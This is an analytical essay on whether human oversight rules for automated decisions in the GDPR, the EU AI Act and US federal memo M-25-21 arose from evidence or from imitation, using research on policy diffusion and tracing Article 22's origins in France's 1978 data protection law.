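# Whether AI regulators converged on human oversight through evidence or imitation

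## Human oversight rules and the ways laws come to resemble each other

Banks, employers and government agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Many of the laws and policies that govern such software contain a human oversight mandate, a rule that a person must be able to supervise, review, override or stop an automated system or its decisions. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have rules of this kind, often in similar words. Lawmakers in several places may have studied the problem and found the same answer. Or they may have copied one another or drawn on the same earlier text, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

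### Three provisions side by side

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision when a contract with the person makes this necessary, when an EU or national law authorises it and sets out safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

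The AI Act's *Article 14* starts much earlier, at the design stage. It requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design "high-risk" systems, a class that includes software for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and halt it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for ineffective oversight, points out that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Article 26 places the staffing duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

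In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, binds only federal agencies. Its oversight practice applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment or safety. In two sentences, it requires agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm. Separate practices require training for operators and, "when appropriate", timely human review for the people affected. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

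| Provision | Who must comply | When the person acts | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: GDPR Article 22 | Any organisation that controls the personal data | Before the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards and on request | Take a real part in the decision, or intervene in it later |
| AI Act: Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | At any time while the system is in use | Understand, monitor, interpret, override, stop |
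| Executive Office of the President: M-25-21 | Federal agencies | During use, and again on appeal | Oversee and intervene, with no list of specific abilities |

All three cover important decisions and assume that a person overseeing the system can correct its mistakes. But that person's involvement has very different legal consequences. Under the GDPR, real human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. Under M-25-21, an AI use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid that classification just by adding a reviewer.

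The texts also differ in whether they apply yet. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow the memo's practices. Article 14 does not apply yet. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an amending regulation of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI covered by product safety law to 2 August 2028. Article 22 is in force but under revision. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, interprets an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the national governments, as dropping those changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package in October. The 2016 wording stands until the Council and the European Parliament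 agree on a final text.

### Four duties under one name

The phrase "human oversight" covers at least four separate duties. Suppose a lender uses software that turns down 1,000 loan applications in a week.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions, which stops the lender from leaving those refusals to the software, though it may be able to rely on the exceptions for contracts or consent. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, so an employee who confirms every decision without reviewing it does not count.

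Under review on request, the software decides and a person steps in only when an applicant objects. If 20 of the 1,000 refused applicants complain, an employee reviews their files. The other 980 refusals stand, including any that were wrong. Article 22(3) and the appeals item in M-25-21 both work this way.

Under a duty to have a human make the final decision, an employee would have to decide each of the 1,000 files before the decision took effect. This duty places the person at the end of the process, whereas a limit on solely automated decisions leaves open where the person contributes. Such a duty is rare in the three texts. The closest example is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified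 and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum work from the two-person requirement on the ground that it is disproportionate.

The rest of Article 14 covers supervisable design, which is first the responsibility of the company that built the scoring software. That company must supply a product that the lender's staff can understand, monitor, override and stop. This duty does not require anyone at the lender to open a particular applicant's file.

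Each duty can fail for a different reason. Review on request does little if wrongly refused applicants don't know they can complain, or don't bother. Having a human make the final decision helps only if the employee is still paying attention after hundreds of files. Designing a system so that staff can oversee it achieves nothing if the lender gives them no time to do so. So a study showing that one of these duties works may give a lawmaker very little evidence about the others.

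Even for a single duty, an organization can comply without achieving the duty's purpose. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a hypothetical checklist for the AI Act: the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. A lender could satisfy the whole checklist while its staff accepted every AI refusal without review. The paper's alternative is to test whether oversight works in the high-risk setting, which is closer to what the Act is meant to achieve.

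### How laws become alike

Political scientists use the term policy convergence when the policies of different jurisdictions become more alike over time, whatever the cause. Policy diffusion means that one jurisdiction's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice. In *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, Gilardi (2012) insists on keeping the two apart, because convergence is an outcome and diffusion is a process that may or may not lead to it. One country's choice can even push another in the opposite direction. Gilardi cites Weyland's work on the spread of democracy, in which some autocrats responded to a democratic transition abroad with repression at home.

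Most accounts of diffusion come down to four mechanisms.

Learning means adopting a policy because of evidence about its effects, including its effects elsewhere. A government considering a smoking ban in bars learns from other governments if it compares cigarette consumption before and after their bans. In the ideal case, policymakers start with some belief about what a ban would do and revise it in light of the evidence from abroad. They revise it more when that evidence is consistent, and less when they were more certain of their initial belief. Gilardi notes that they may also take mental shortcuts, which can introduce errors, so a government can learn from others and still reach the wrong conclusion.

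Emulation, or imitation, means adopting a policy because respected others have it or because it is seen as proper, without evidence of its effects. Women's suffrage spread partly this way after the 1930s, as domestic conditions came to matter less and letting women vote became expected of any modern state.

Competition means adopting a policy to gain or keep trade, investment or market access. A country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors if rival coffee exporters have already signed them. Competition can raise standards as well as lower them. When California tightened its rules on car emissions, manufacturers had to meet them or lose a large market. Firms that have already paid to meet a strict rule have a reason to want the same rule in their home country.

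Coercion means adopting a policy because a stronger body requires it or makes a benefit conditional on it. For example, countries in Central and Eastern Europe had to adopt the EU's existing laws to join. Gilardi would prefer to exclude coercion from diffusion because it runs from the top down rather than between equals, but includes it because much of the literature does.

Two other explanations don't involve diffusion. One is that governments may respond separately to the same problem. Two countries on fault lines, for example, can each tighten their building codes after earthquakes without having read the other's. A rule has an independent origin in this sense if its drafters reached it by their own analysis, without relying on another jurisdiction's conclusion.

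The other possibility is a common source, an earlier text or expert group from which several later rules take their content. The idea goes back to 1889, when the statistician Francis Galton commented on a paper that compared laws of marriage and descent across many societies. Galton objected that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from one place, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Ten societies with the same custom could then amount to a single observation. If the common source is another country's statute, the later adopters are responding to that country's choice, so the case also counts as diffusion. If it is an expert committee's report, several governments can end up with the same rule without influencing one another.

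### What "evidence or imitation" leaves out

Asking whether regulators followed evidence or imitated each other covers only learning and emulation. It leaves out governments that adopt a rule to keep their access to a market, to comply with a stronger body's demand, or to act on a principle.

A legislature can justify a rule on principle, by arguing that people are owed a certain kind of treatment whatever results it produces. One practising lawyer's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, ties the GDPR rule closely to human dignity, on the grounds that the law keeps a person from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. This is one reading, and the people who drafted the rule may have had other reasons. A legislature that did reason this way would not be ignoring the evidence, because an experiment can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes but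 not whether someone about to lose a benefit is owed a decision by a human.

The effectiveness justification for human oversight is that it improves outcomes, a claim that evidence can refute. Article 14 of the AI Act rests mainly on this justification, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), written while the Act was still a draft, treats the abilities listed in Article 14 as indicators of whether oversight is effective. The drafters also named automation bias as a way overseers fail. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions.

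In practice the two justifications overlap. The fundamental rights that Article 14 protects include dignity, and whether a rule respects dignity depends partly on facts. If a tired employee signs an applicant's refusal without reading it, the machine has in effect made the decision. Evidence that reviewers routinely approve a machine's decisions therefore matters under both justifications. It is a reason to doubt a rule that is defended as effective. If the rule is defended on grounds of dignity, the same evidence shows that this particular arrangement doesn't meet the principle's demands, and the usual response would be to ask for better review.

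Whether a rule was copied is also a poor guide to its quality. In one bad case, which Gilardi retells, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the Mexican constitution, and Venezuela, which was on the Mexican list, blacklisted itself. But a small legislature that copies a well-tested rule benefits from the testing even if none of its members has read the studies. Many states adopted women's suffrage because others had, and few people would count that against it. Independent work doesn't guarantee a good rule either, since two legislatures can separately rely on the same untested hunch about what a human overseer can do. The quality of a rule depends on the evidence behind its first version and on whether that evidence still applies where the rule is adopted.

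Regulators may also agree less than their wording suggests. Weyland, again in Gilardi's account, distinguishes a principle, meaning a general guideline that leaves the design open, from a model, which is one specific design. Countries tend to adopt models, such as Chile's privatised pensions, more or less intact. General guidelines such as universal health coverage prompt similar reforms in many countries, but governments carry them out in more varied ways. Human oversight looks much more like a guideline. In an EU country, a job applicant rejected by hiring software can invoke Article 22 today if no person took a meaningful part in the decision, but the design duties in Article 14 will not apply to the software until December 2027. In the United States, M-25-21 does not cover applicants to private companies. If the employer is a federal agency and the software's output was a principal basis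 for the rejection, the applicant should have access to a timely human review, when appropriate, unless the agency's chief AI officer has waived the requirement.

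## How researchers tell learning from copying

If three neighbouring states pass laws within four years that let people request a human review when software cuts their benefits, the later states may have copied the earlier ones. Or all three may have bought the same faulty software, and each legislature may have responded to complaints from its own residents. The laws could have passed on the same dates in either case. Researchers call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected that societies with similar customs might have copied them from one another.

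According to Gilardi's survey of the field, researchers must first show that governments influenced one another, rather than reacting separately to a common shock. They must then show how, which is hard to do with the usual data. Researchers have used similar measures of other governments' policies for three different explanations. Many studies count how many governments already have the policy and treat a high count as a sign of a strong norm, and so of emulation. But a study of pension privatisation used the share of earlier adopters in the region to measure learning, and a study of capital taxes used the average rate in other countries to measure competition.

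### Why isolated governments can look like imitators

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Volden, Ting and Carpenter showed that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. In their model, each government chooses between its existing policy and a new one in each of two periods. It knows where the new policy stands ideologically but not how well it works. A government that tries the policy in the first period finds out, and can then keep it or return to the old one. Governments learn only from their own trials in one version of the model, and also from everyone else's in the other.

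Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a new policy is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than the old one, and a mildly opposed government subtracts 2 points for each period it uses the policy because of its ideological dislike. If it tries the policy, it expects to lose 2 points in the first period. In the second, it keeps the policy if it worked, gaining 8 points, and drops it if it didn't, so it gains 4 on average. The expected total is a gain of 2 points, so the government will try the policy on its own. A more strongly opposed government, which subtracts 6 points per period, expects to lose 6 and then gain 2, so it never tries the policy on its own.

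If the governments can watch each other, the mildly opposed one does better to wait for another government to try the policy, since it avoids the early loss and still expects 4 points later. The more strongly opposed one adopts after all if the policy succeeds elsewhere. A government whose ideological opposition counts for 12 points against the policy stays out in both versions, because even a policy that works wouldn't outweigh that opposition. Other governments' results change a government's decision only when its ideology isn't strong enough to determine the choice regardless.

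McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, explains which familiar signs of diffusion also appear when governments don't influence one another. Some states adopt early and others late because they differ in, for instance, the strength of local interest groups. With more than two periods, similar conditions and a crisis that draws attention to the problem can produce an S-shaped curve, in which adoptions start slowly, speed up and then taper off. Similar states adopt together because they face similar pressures.

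According to McCann, four observations would point to learning from others:

- Governments are more likely to adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere.
- Success makes more difference to ideologically moderate governments than to extreme ones.
- Governments with a middling chance of adopting for domestic reasons become more likely to do so the longer other moderate governments keep the policy.
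- Similar governments abandon the policy, and these abandonments cluster by similarity rather than by date.

A researcher needs to know what happened after adoption to check any of these. Adoption dates alone won't do.

*Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam, 2016) used a computer simulation of 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. Each state started with the less effective of two policies and had ten chances to switch. In one scenario states consulted only their own experience, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours' experience. The results supported the warning that clusters of adoption can suggest diffusion where none took place. Frequent reversals were a better sign of diffusion, because states that learned from their neighbours switched back and forth in a way that isolated states did not, even though the simulation included no changes of government. Adam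 gives the real example of Bavaria, where a conservative coalition introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. However, the simulated result depends on Adam's learning rules, and a real government may drop an unpopular fee without studying other states' policies.

### What each method can show

Adoption timing models try to predict when a government will adopt a policy. They start with domestic conditions such as wealth, party control and the size of the problem, and add a term for what other governments have done. In its common form, this term is a weighted average:

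influence on country A = (weight of B × B's policy last year) + (weight of C × C's policy last year) + …

The weights reflect a theory about which countries influence each other. They might be 1 for neighbours and 0 for everyone else, or rise with the similarity of two countries' exports. If the term still helps to predict adoption once the model includes domestic conditions, the researcher infers that governments influenced each other. In an example from Gilardi's survey, Simmons and Elkins studied the rules on foreign exchange and capital flows in 182 countries. A country was more likely to change its rules if its competitors for capital had done so, and also if countries with the same main religion had. But an unmeasured shock that hits all the neighbours at once can produce the same result, and statistical corrections only partly solve this problem.

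DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied this approach to 602 state policies adopted from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of adoption was whether nearby states already had the policy. Since then, it has been whether states under the same party's control have it. For example, Republican-leaning states held back from expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, although the federal government paid almost the whole cost and a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

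The timing of adoptions reveals little about why policies spread. In the older pattern, proximity predicted adoption well, but DellaVigna and Kim note that this would happen whether nearby states learned from each other, competed for the same businesses or simply had similar voters. They had no law texts, and for most policies they had no measure of whether the policy worked. For a smaller group that economists had evaluated, they could separate effective policies from ineffective ones, and the role of party politics had grown for both kinds.

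Comparing pairs of jurisdictions tests for learning more directly, because researchers can include what happened in the jurisdiction that adopted the policy first. In an early study of this kind, Volden found that US states were more likely to follow another state's children's health insurance programme if that programme had reduced the share of poor children who were uninsured.

Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, used the same design to study cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 mostly rich countries. Each of the 3,332 observations paired a country that had already cut benefits with one that might follow. Gilardi recorded how unemployment changed in the first country and how its governing party did at the next election. Neither result seemed to matter when all governments were pooled, but a pattern appeared when the analysis took party into account.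 If the second country had an entirely left-wing government, a good unemployment result in the first raised the probability of a matching cut by about 7 percentage points. For an entirely right-wing government, a good election result raised it by about 4 points. Right-wing governments did not respond to unemployment results and were willing to cut benefits anyway.

This is some of the better evidence that governments learn, including about their chances of re-election. It is still indirect, because a second government that makes the same cut may be imitating the first or may have its own reasons.

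Experiments remove much of this doubt because the researcher controls what officials read. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports two experiments within national surveys of US municipal officials. The officials read about other cities' policies on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Those who opposed a policy on ideological grounds were relatively unwilling to learn more about it. Stressing the policy's success could overcome this reluctance, and so could mentioning that officials from their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Asking to read more is a much smaller step than voting for a law, but the result fits Gilardi's finding that the same information affects different governments differently.

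Text-reuse methods compare the laws themselves. Software typically sets aside stock phrases that appear in most statutes, cuts each text into short runs of words, and looks for runs that two texts share. A long, unusual passage in two laws is strong evidence of a link, and a shared mistake is stronger evidence. Venezuela's tax law, for example, refers to the Mexican constitution, a mistake its drafters are unlikely to have made independently. But a match doesn't show why the later drafters used the words or, without dates, which law came first. Both sets of drafters may have copied a third text. Software that looks for identical words can also miss a link when a passage has been translated.

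Similar content is much weaker evidence. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) checked the public registers in which governments describe the AI systems they use for 23 kinds of information, such as a system's name or whether a person is involved. They scored 120 pairs of registers by dividing the number of items both include by the number at least one includes. The average was 0.53, so a typical pair shared about half of its combined items. If governments were copying the latest registers, those launched close together should be more alike. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and the rest 0.504, a difference that could easily be chance. Chile and Colombia had the most similar registers, which may reflect regional borrowing, but Mexico's register was almost as similar to a repository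 that covers organisations in the EU region.

Das and Guha warn that registers may look alike because governments face similar administrative problems or have few categories for describing AI. The same caution applies to human oversight mandates, since there are few ways to write that a person must be able to stop a machine.

The remaining method, process tracing, follows a single decision through drafts, minutes, citations and interviews. Of these methods, only process tracing can uncover an official's note that a clause came from abroad, or show that a committee changed its mind after reading a study. It is slow, and its results are hard to generalise. Documents also contain the reasons officials were willing to write down, which may not be their actual reasons. Gilardi notes in his survey that virtually all qualitative studies find at least some diffusion. Officials read widely, so it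 is unsurprising to find foreign influence in a file, and researchers still need to establish whether the decision would have been different without it.

### The record on learning and emulation

In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of their 2008 book *The Global Diffusion of Markets and Democracy*, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons summed up seven statistical studies of how free markets and liberal politics spread. The studies covered democracy, a women's rights treaty, corporate taxes, public employment, privatisation, investment treaties and capital flows. Following another country's policy counted as learning only if there were signs that a country had acted on evidence that the policy had worked in comparable countries. Learning, by that test, had not been particularly important, and neither had coercion, but there was strong support for competition and emulation.

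Corporate tax changes spread through competition. After the United States cut its rate and closed loopholes in 1986, other rich countries moved in the same direction because they feared losing investors, despite evidence that the approach would not work for them. Privatisation looked more like emulation. Countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to sell state-owned firms, although economists had struggled to show that selling them made the firms more profitable or the economy more productive.

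Lee and Strang's study of public employment covered 26 countries from 1980 to 1997. Governments were more likely to cut public jobs when countries that had done so were growing well, but they did not respond when countries that had added public jobs were growing well. They used evidence only when it agreed with what most economists already believed. A lawmaker who is sure that human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes could likewise read the research on reviewers and remember only the successes.

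Garrett and colleagues conclude that rational learning is too demanding for governments, because the effects of a policy abroad are hard to identify. But the studies of investment treaties and capital flows did find that governments were more likely to act when earlier adopters had benefited. The study of the women's rights treaty found no learning largely because it did not explicitly test for it.

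Meseguer and Gilardi (2009), in *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?*, admired the book but doubted that its mechanisms were as separate as the tests assumed. A government that copies a prestigious country may want similar status or may be taking a shortcut to information about what works, and the data would look the same. Most of the studies also assumed that a mechanism affects every government equally. That assumption can hide an effect, as in Gilardi's later study of benefit cuts, where the response to results disappeared when all governments were pooled.

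Meseguer and Gilardi also objected that researchers mostly study policies that spread very quickly. Studying only jurisdictions with a human oversight mandate creates a similar problem, because it leaves out governments that considered the rule and decided against it.

By 2012, Gilardi saw more support for learning. Several studies had found that governments were more likely to adopt a policy if it had succeeded elsewhere. One of them, on hospital financing, found that other countries' results mattered more over time, whereas a theory of emulation would predict that they matter less. Gilardi still thought nobody had conclusively demonstrated any of the three mechanisms of competition, learning and emulation.

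Researchers disagree partly over how much reasoning a government must do before it counts as learning. Weyland traced pension and health reforms in Latin America and found that officials were trying to solve real problems but relied on mental shortcuts. Chile had privatised its pensions in 1981, and officials in neighbouring countries paid more attention to this vivid, nearby case than to experience elsewhere (availability). They took its early success as proof that it would work for them (representativeness), although the rise in savings that impressed them had mostly other causes. They then stayed close to the Chilean design (anchoring). Expertise helped countries adapt the model. Costa Rica and Brazil, which had strong social policy agencies, changed it more than Bolivia and El Salvador did.

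Meseguer and Gilardi thought Weyland had not refuted rational learning. Enthusiasm for the Chilean model faded as its costs became clearer, and several countries looked as far away as Latvia and Sweden for ways to fix its problems. Shortcuts may describe the first few years of a reform better than the years that follow. So even if countries hastily adopted a rule that is only a few years old, that doesn't rule out learning later.

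### Five questions for each rule

Statistics are of limited use for studying human oversight mandates in the EU, the UK and the US because the mandates are few, impose different duties, and influenced one another's drafts long before any had measurable effects. Evidence of learning or copying therefore has to come mainly from documents, and five questions help in reading them.

1. What did the authors cite? A study of how well people supervise machines suggests learning, while a bare reference to another jurisdiction's law suggests emulation or a common source. But officials can add citations after they have made up their minds, and they may cite a foreign law because they have examined its results. Statutes rarely carry footnotes, so silence proves little unless the impact assessments and committee reports are silent too.

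2. Did the evidence exist when they wrote? Nobody can learn from a study that comes out later. Nor can a legislature that copies Article 14 of the AI Act before its duties apply have learned from how they work in practice. Dates can mislead in both directions. Drafters may have relied on older research from another field, such as work on pilots and autopilots, and a study that was available may have gone unread.

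3. Does the later text repeat the earlier one's wording, including its peculiarities? An odd list of items in the same order, or a cross-reference that makes no sense in its new home, is hard to explain without copying. Shared wording may still follow real study. A committee can spend a year comparing options and then borrow the best clause, partly so that companies don't have to comply with two versions of it. Different wording is no proof of independence either, since a good drafter rewrites borrowed ideas in the local style.

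4. Did the same people or committees work on both texts? Overlapping membership gives a plausible route for an idea, as the American-trained economists did for privatisation. In a small field, though, some overlap is likely even where it had no effect. An expert who sits on two committees may also bring the second one evidence as well as a draft.

5. Did the rule change when the evidence changed? A government that narrows or strengthens a rule after new findings, without a change of party, is behaving as a learner would. The revision could also come from lobbying or from the cost of compliance, so it matters whether it addresses the fault that researchers found. A rule that stays the same is harder to interpret. Its authors may have ignored the new evidence, the legislature may not have found the time to act on it, or they may be defending a principle such as dignity.

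## The limit on solely automated decisions, from France in 1978 to the GDPR

The rule in Article 22 of the GDPR began in a French law of 1978, then passed to the EU and from there to other countries. Enough drafts and explanations survive to trace it from one text to the next.

### The French law and its reasons

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported a French government plan, named SAFARI, to connect public files through a single identification number for each person. Vitalis recalls in *Informatique et liberté* that the headline linked the name to a hunt for the French. The prime minister barred government departments from connecting any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission of senior judges, professors and officials to propose safeguards.

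The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) began by examining files on employment, health, social security, tax and banking, and by meeting the trade unions nine times and the employers' federation six times. It looked for specific cases in which computers had already harmed people's freedoms but found few. Some private agencies offered to warn employers about supposedly untrustworthy workers, for instance, but they did not yet use computerised files. The commission expected the serious risks to come later, once public bodies had finished building files on tens of millions of people.

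One of those risks was that people would trust a computer's results because computers had a reputation for never being wrong. The commission wrote that a program could detect contradictions in its data but would not flag a biased or unlawful conclusion, and that whoever had used the program would usually want to invoke its authority. It considered computers useful for preparing a decision if a person really exercised judgement before making it, but thought that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a machine would be an abdication. The commission had no cases to cite in support of these arguments. It also feared that the specialists who built planning models would end up making the decisions, but admitted that it had no French experience of this to go on.

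In its closing list of main proposals, the commission preferred procedures, such as an independent supervisory authority and a right for people to see and challenge the data held about them. The list did not include a ban on solely automated decisions. The ban appeared a year later, in the government's bill of August 1976. Under the bill, no court or administrative decision "involving an assessment of human behaviour" could have automated processing of information as its "sole basis" (translated from the French text reprinted in Djeffal (2020), *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*).

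Parliament extended the rule to private decisions, such as those of banks and employers, and narrowed it to processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality. It also removed the word "sole" from the rule for courts. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977) already has this stricter rule in a separate paragraph. Under the law of January 1978, a judge could not base a decision even partly on a computer-generated personality profile, while a welfare official or an employer could use one as long as it was not the only basis.

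Djeffal also summarises the reasons given in a 1977 parliamentary report. The legislators were reacting to "crime coefficients" in the United States, which Djeffal compares to the software American courts now use to predict reoffending. They worried that decisions would lose their "humane character", although they accepted that human decisions could be wrong too. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all in decisions that require interpreting the law.

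France probably had no foreign rule to copy. According to Djeffal, the early data protection laws of Hesse and West Germany did not address automated decisions. Vitalis describes the Swedish, American and German rules of the time as concerned only with individual privacy. The 1975 commission had studied the foreign laws and found them interesting but too recent to settle anything. The French rule therefore seems to have originated independently, though the United States served as an example of what to avoid.

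The years after 1978 also suggest that the rule was not so obvious that any legislature would have arrived at it independently. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened for signature Convention 108, the first international treaty on data protection. Its drafters did not include the French rule, and very few countries adopted one like it before the EU required them to.

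### From a French ban to a European right

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive on data protection, a type of EU law that member states must write into their own legislation. The proposal included a right to protection from "an administrative or private decision involving an assessment of his conduct" if its "sole basis" was automatic processing "defining his profile or personality". This wording is close to a translation of the French paragraph on administrative and private decisions. The French law also contains the pairs "administrative or private" and "profile or personality", which two sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently.

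Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, also report that the rule entered the directive at France's insistence and followed the French model. Djeffal cites an account in which other governments disagreed about whether to have such a rule at all.

| Text | Decisions covered | Processing covered | When it may be the only basis |
|---|---|---|---|
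| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions that assess human behaviour | Any automated processing of information | Never |
| French law, 1978 | The same, plus private decisions | Processing that defines a person's profile or personality | Never; for courts, not even a partial basis |
| Commission draft, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions that assess conduct | Processing that defines a person's profile or personality | Never |
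| Commission draft, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that adversely affect the person | Processing that defines a personality profile | For a contract, or under a law with safeguards |
| Directive 95/46/EC, Article 15, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects | Processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct | For a contract, or under a law with safeguards |
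| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Any automated processing of personal data | For a contract, under a law with safeguards, or with explicit consent |

All of these texts use the word "sole" or "solely", but much of the rest changed. The French law prohibited certain conduct by decision-makers, while the European texts give a right to the person affected. The special rule for courts disappeared in 1990 because the Commission's draft covered only administrative and private decisions. The exceptions grew. In 1992 the European Parliament asked for one based on consent, together with a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. The Commission's next draft allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law but left out consent, which returned in the GDPR.

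The duty to provide human review on request, which now seems central to Article 22, came more than thirty years after the first limit on solely automated decisions. The 1995 directive gave, as an example of a safeguard, arrangements that let a person put their point of view, but it did not specify who or what would consider it. The right "to obtain human intervention" first appeared in the Commission's 2012 GDPR proposal, again as an example. The final text made it a minimum requirement for the contract and consent exceptions.

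The European Parliament tried to go further in its 2014 version, which would have covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment with an explanation. The word "predominantly" was dropped in negotiations with the Council. Bygrave points out in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that the final text did become broader in another way. The directive had applied only to decisions based on a personal profile, whereas under Article 22 profiling is just one example of automated processing.

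Once the directive was in force, every member state had to adopt a rule on automated decisions, including those whose governments had doubted that it was needed. Political scientists would class this as coercion, though of an unusual kind, since the countries under the obligation had helped write the directive. The number of member states with the rule is therefore almost no evidence of its merits, because they all have it as a result of a single French choice that was accepted once in Brussels.

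French legislators later borrowed from the EU text in turn. In March 2018 the French Senate's laws committee adopted an amendment by its rapporteur, Joissains (*Aperçu de l'amendement*, 2018), that rewrote the French article in the GDPR's terms. It used the regulation's definition of profiling and referred to decisions that produce legal effects. But the amendment kept a separate rule for courts, which EU law had never copied.

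### A danger still to come

The Commission gave two main reasons for the rule, both of which Djeffal quotes. In 1990 it argued that if large institutions made decisions purely from someone's "data shadow", that person would lose the ability to influence those decisions. In 1992 it added that software output had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission wrote that this "may become a major problem in future".

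The second reason fairly describes automation bias and restates what the French commission wrote in 1975 about the computer's reputation for never being wrong. Bygrave finds much the same concerns behind every generation of the rule, namely a fear for human dignity if machines determine people's lives and a wish to keep humans responsible for decisions that seriously affect other people.

Very little of this was evidence about how well human oversight works. The American crime coefficients showed that a practice existed, but not how often it went wrong or whether a judge would do better without them. None of the reasons Djeffal reports from 1977 or 1992 is a study of people working with a machine's output. The best empirical work in this history, the French inquiry of 1975, found few existing harms. The inquiry recommended acting anyway because safeguards would take time to have an effect.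 The rule therefore came from reasoning about institutions and from foresight. The foresight was good in one respect, since software that scores offenders, borrowers and job applicants is now common.

The remedy fits the reasoning less well. In 1992 the Commission was worried about an official who sees the machine's answer and defers to it. A rule against solely automated decisions does not obviously apply to that official. If a benefits office has software recommend 500 refusals and a clerk approves them all in an afternoon, a person has taken part in every decision. France's rule for its courts would have dealt with this, because it kept the profile out of the decision altogether. The European Parliament's word "predominantly" might have dealt with it too. EU lawmakers twice had a version that addressed the stated fear, and both times they ended up with "solely".

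They may have had practical reasons. A ban on any decision that relies partly on a computer would have outlawed much useful work, and by the time of the GDPR the Commission was openly worried about holding back useful services. But a legislature that had started from evidence about over-reliance would probably have spent more effort on what the human has to do. The word "solely" was already in the French text, and that seems to be at least part of the explanation.

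The rule makes better sense as a principle than as a way to reduce errors. The French legislators of 1977 conceded that people make mistakes, so they can hardly have wanted human decisions only for their accuracy. They wanted someone to answer for each decision. A clerk who approves a refusal can at least be named and questioned, which is useful even if the clerk is no better than the software at spotting errors. The lack of evidence about error rates is therefore a weaker criticism of the rule. The 1992 explanation is harder to defend this way because it is a claim about how officials behave.

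Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares the European and American approaches. European law treated automated processing of personal data as a matter of dignity and gave people a right to human involvement, while American law promoted full automation as a way to establish the fairness and objectivity of computers. The Commission saw danger in the computer's apparent objectivity, which Americans took as a reason to use it. Jones wrote before the current American rules on human oversight, so the contrast describes the period in which the European rule took shape. For that period, it is a strong objection to the idea that the facts alone led regulators to the rule. Americans had more experience than the French with the technology, including the scores that had alarmed the French parliament, but did not conclude that people needed a right to a human decision.

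### Little enforcement, and the word "meaningful"

Article 15 of the directive had little visible effect. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) describes it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent. It was never central to a case before the EU's Court of Justice, and national courts rarely ruled on it. Some scholars called it a second-class right.

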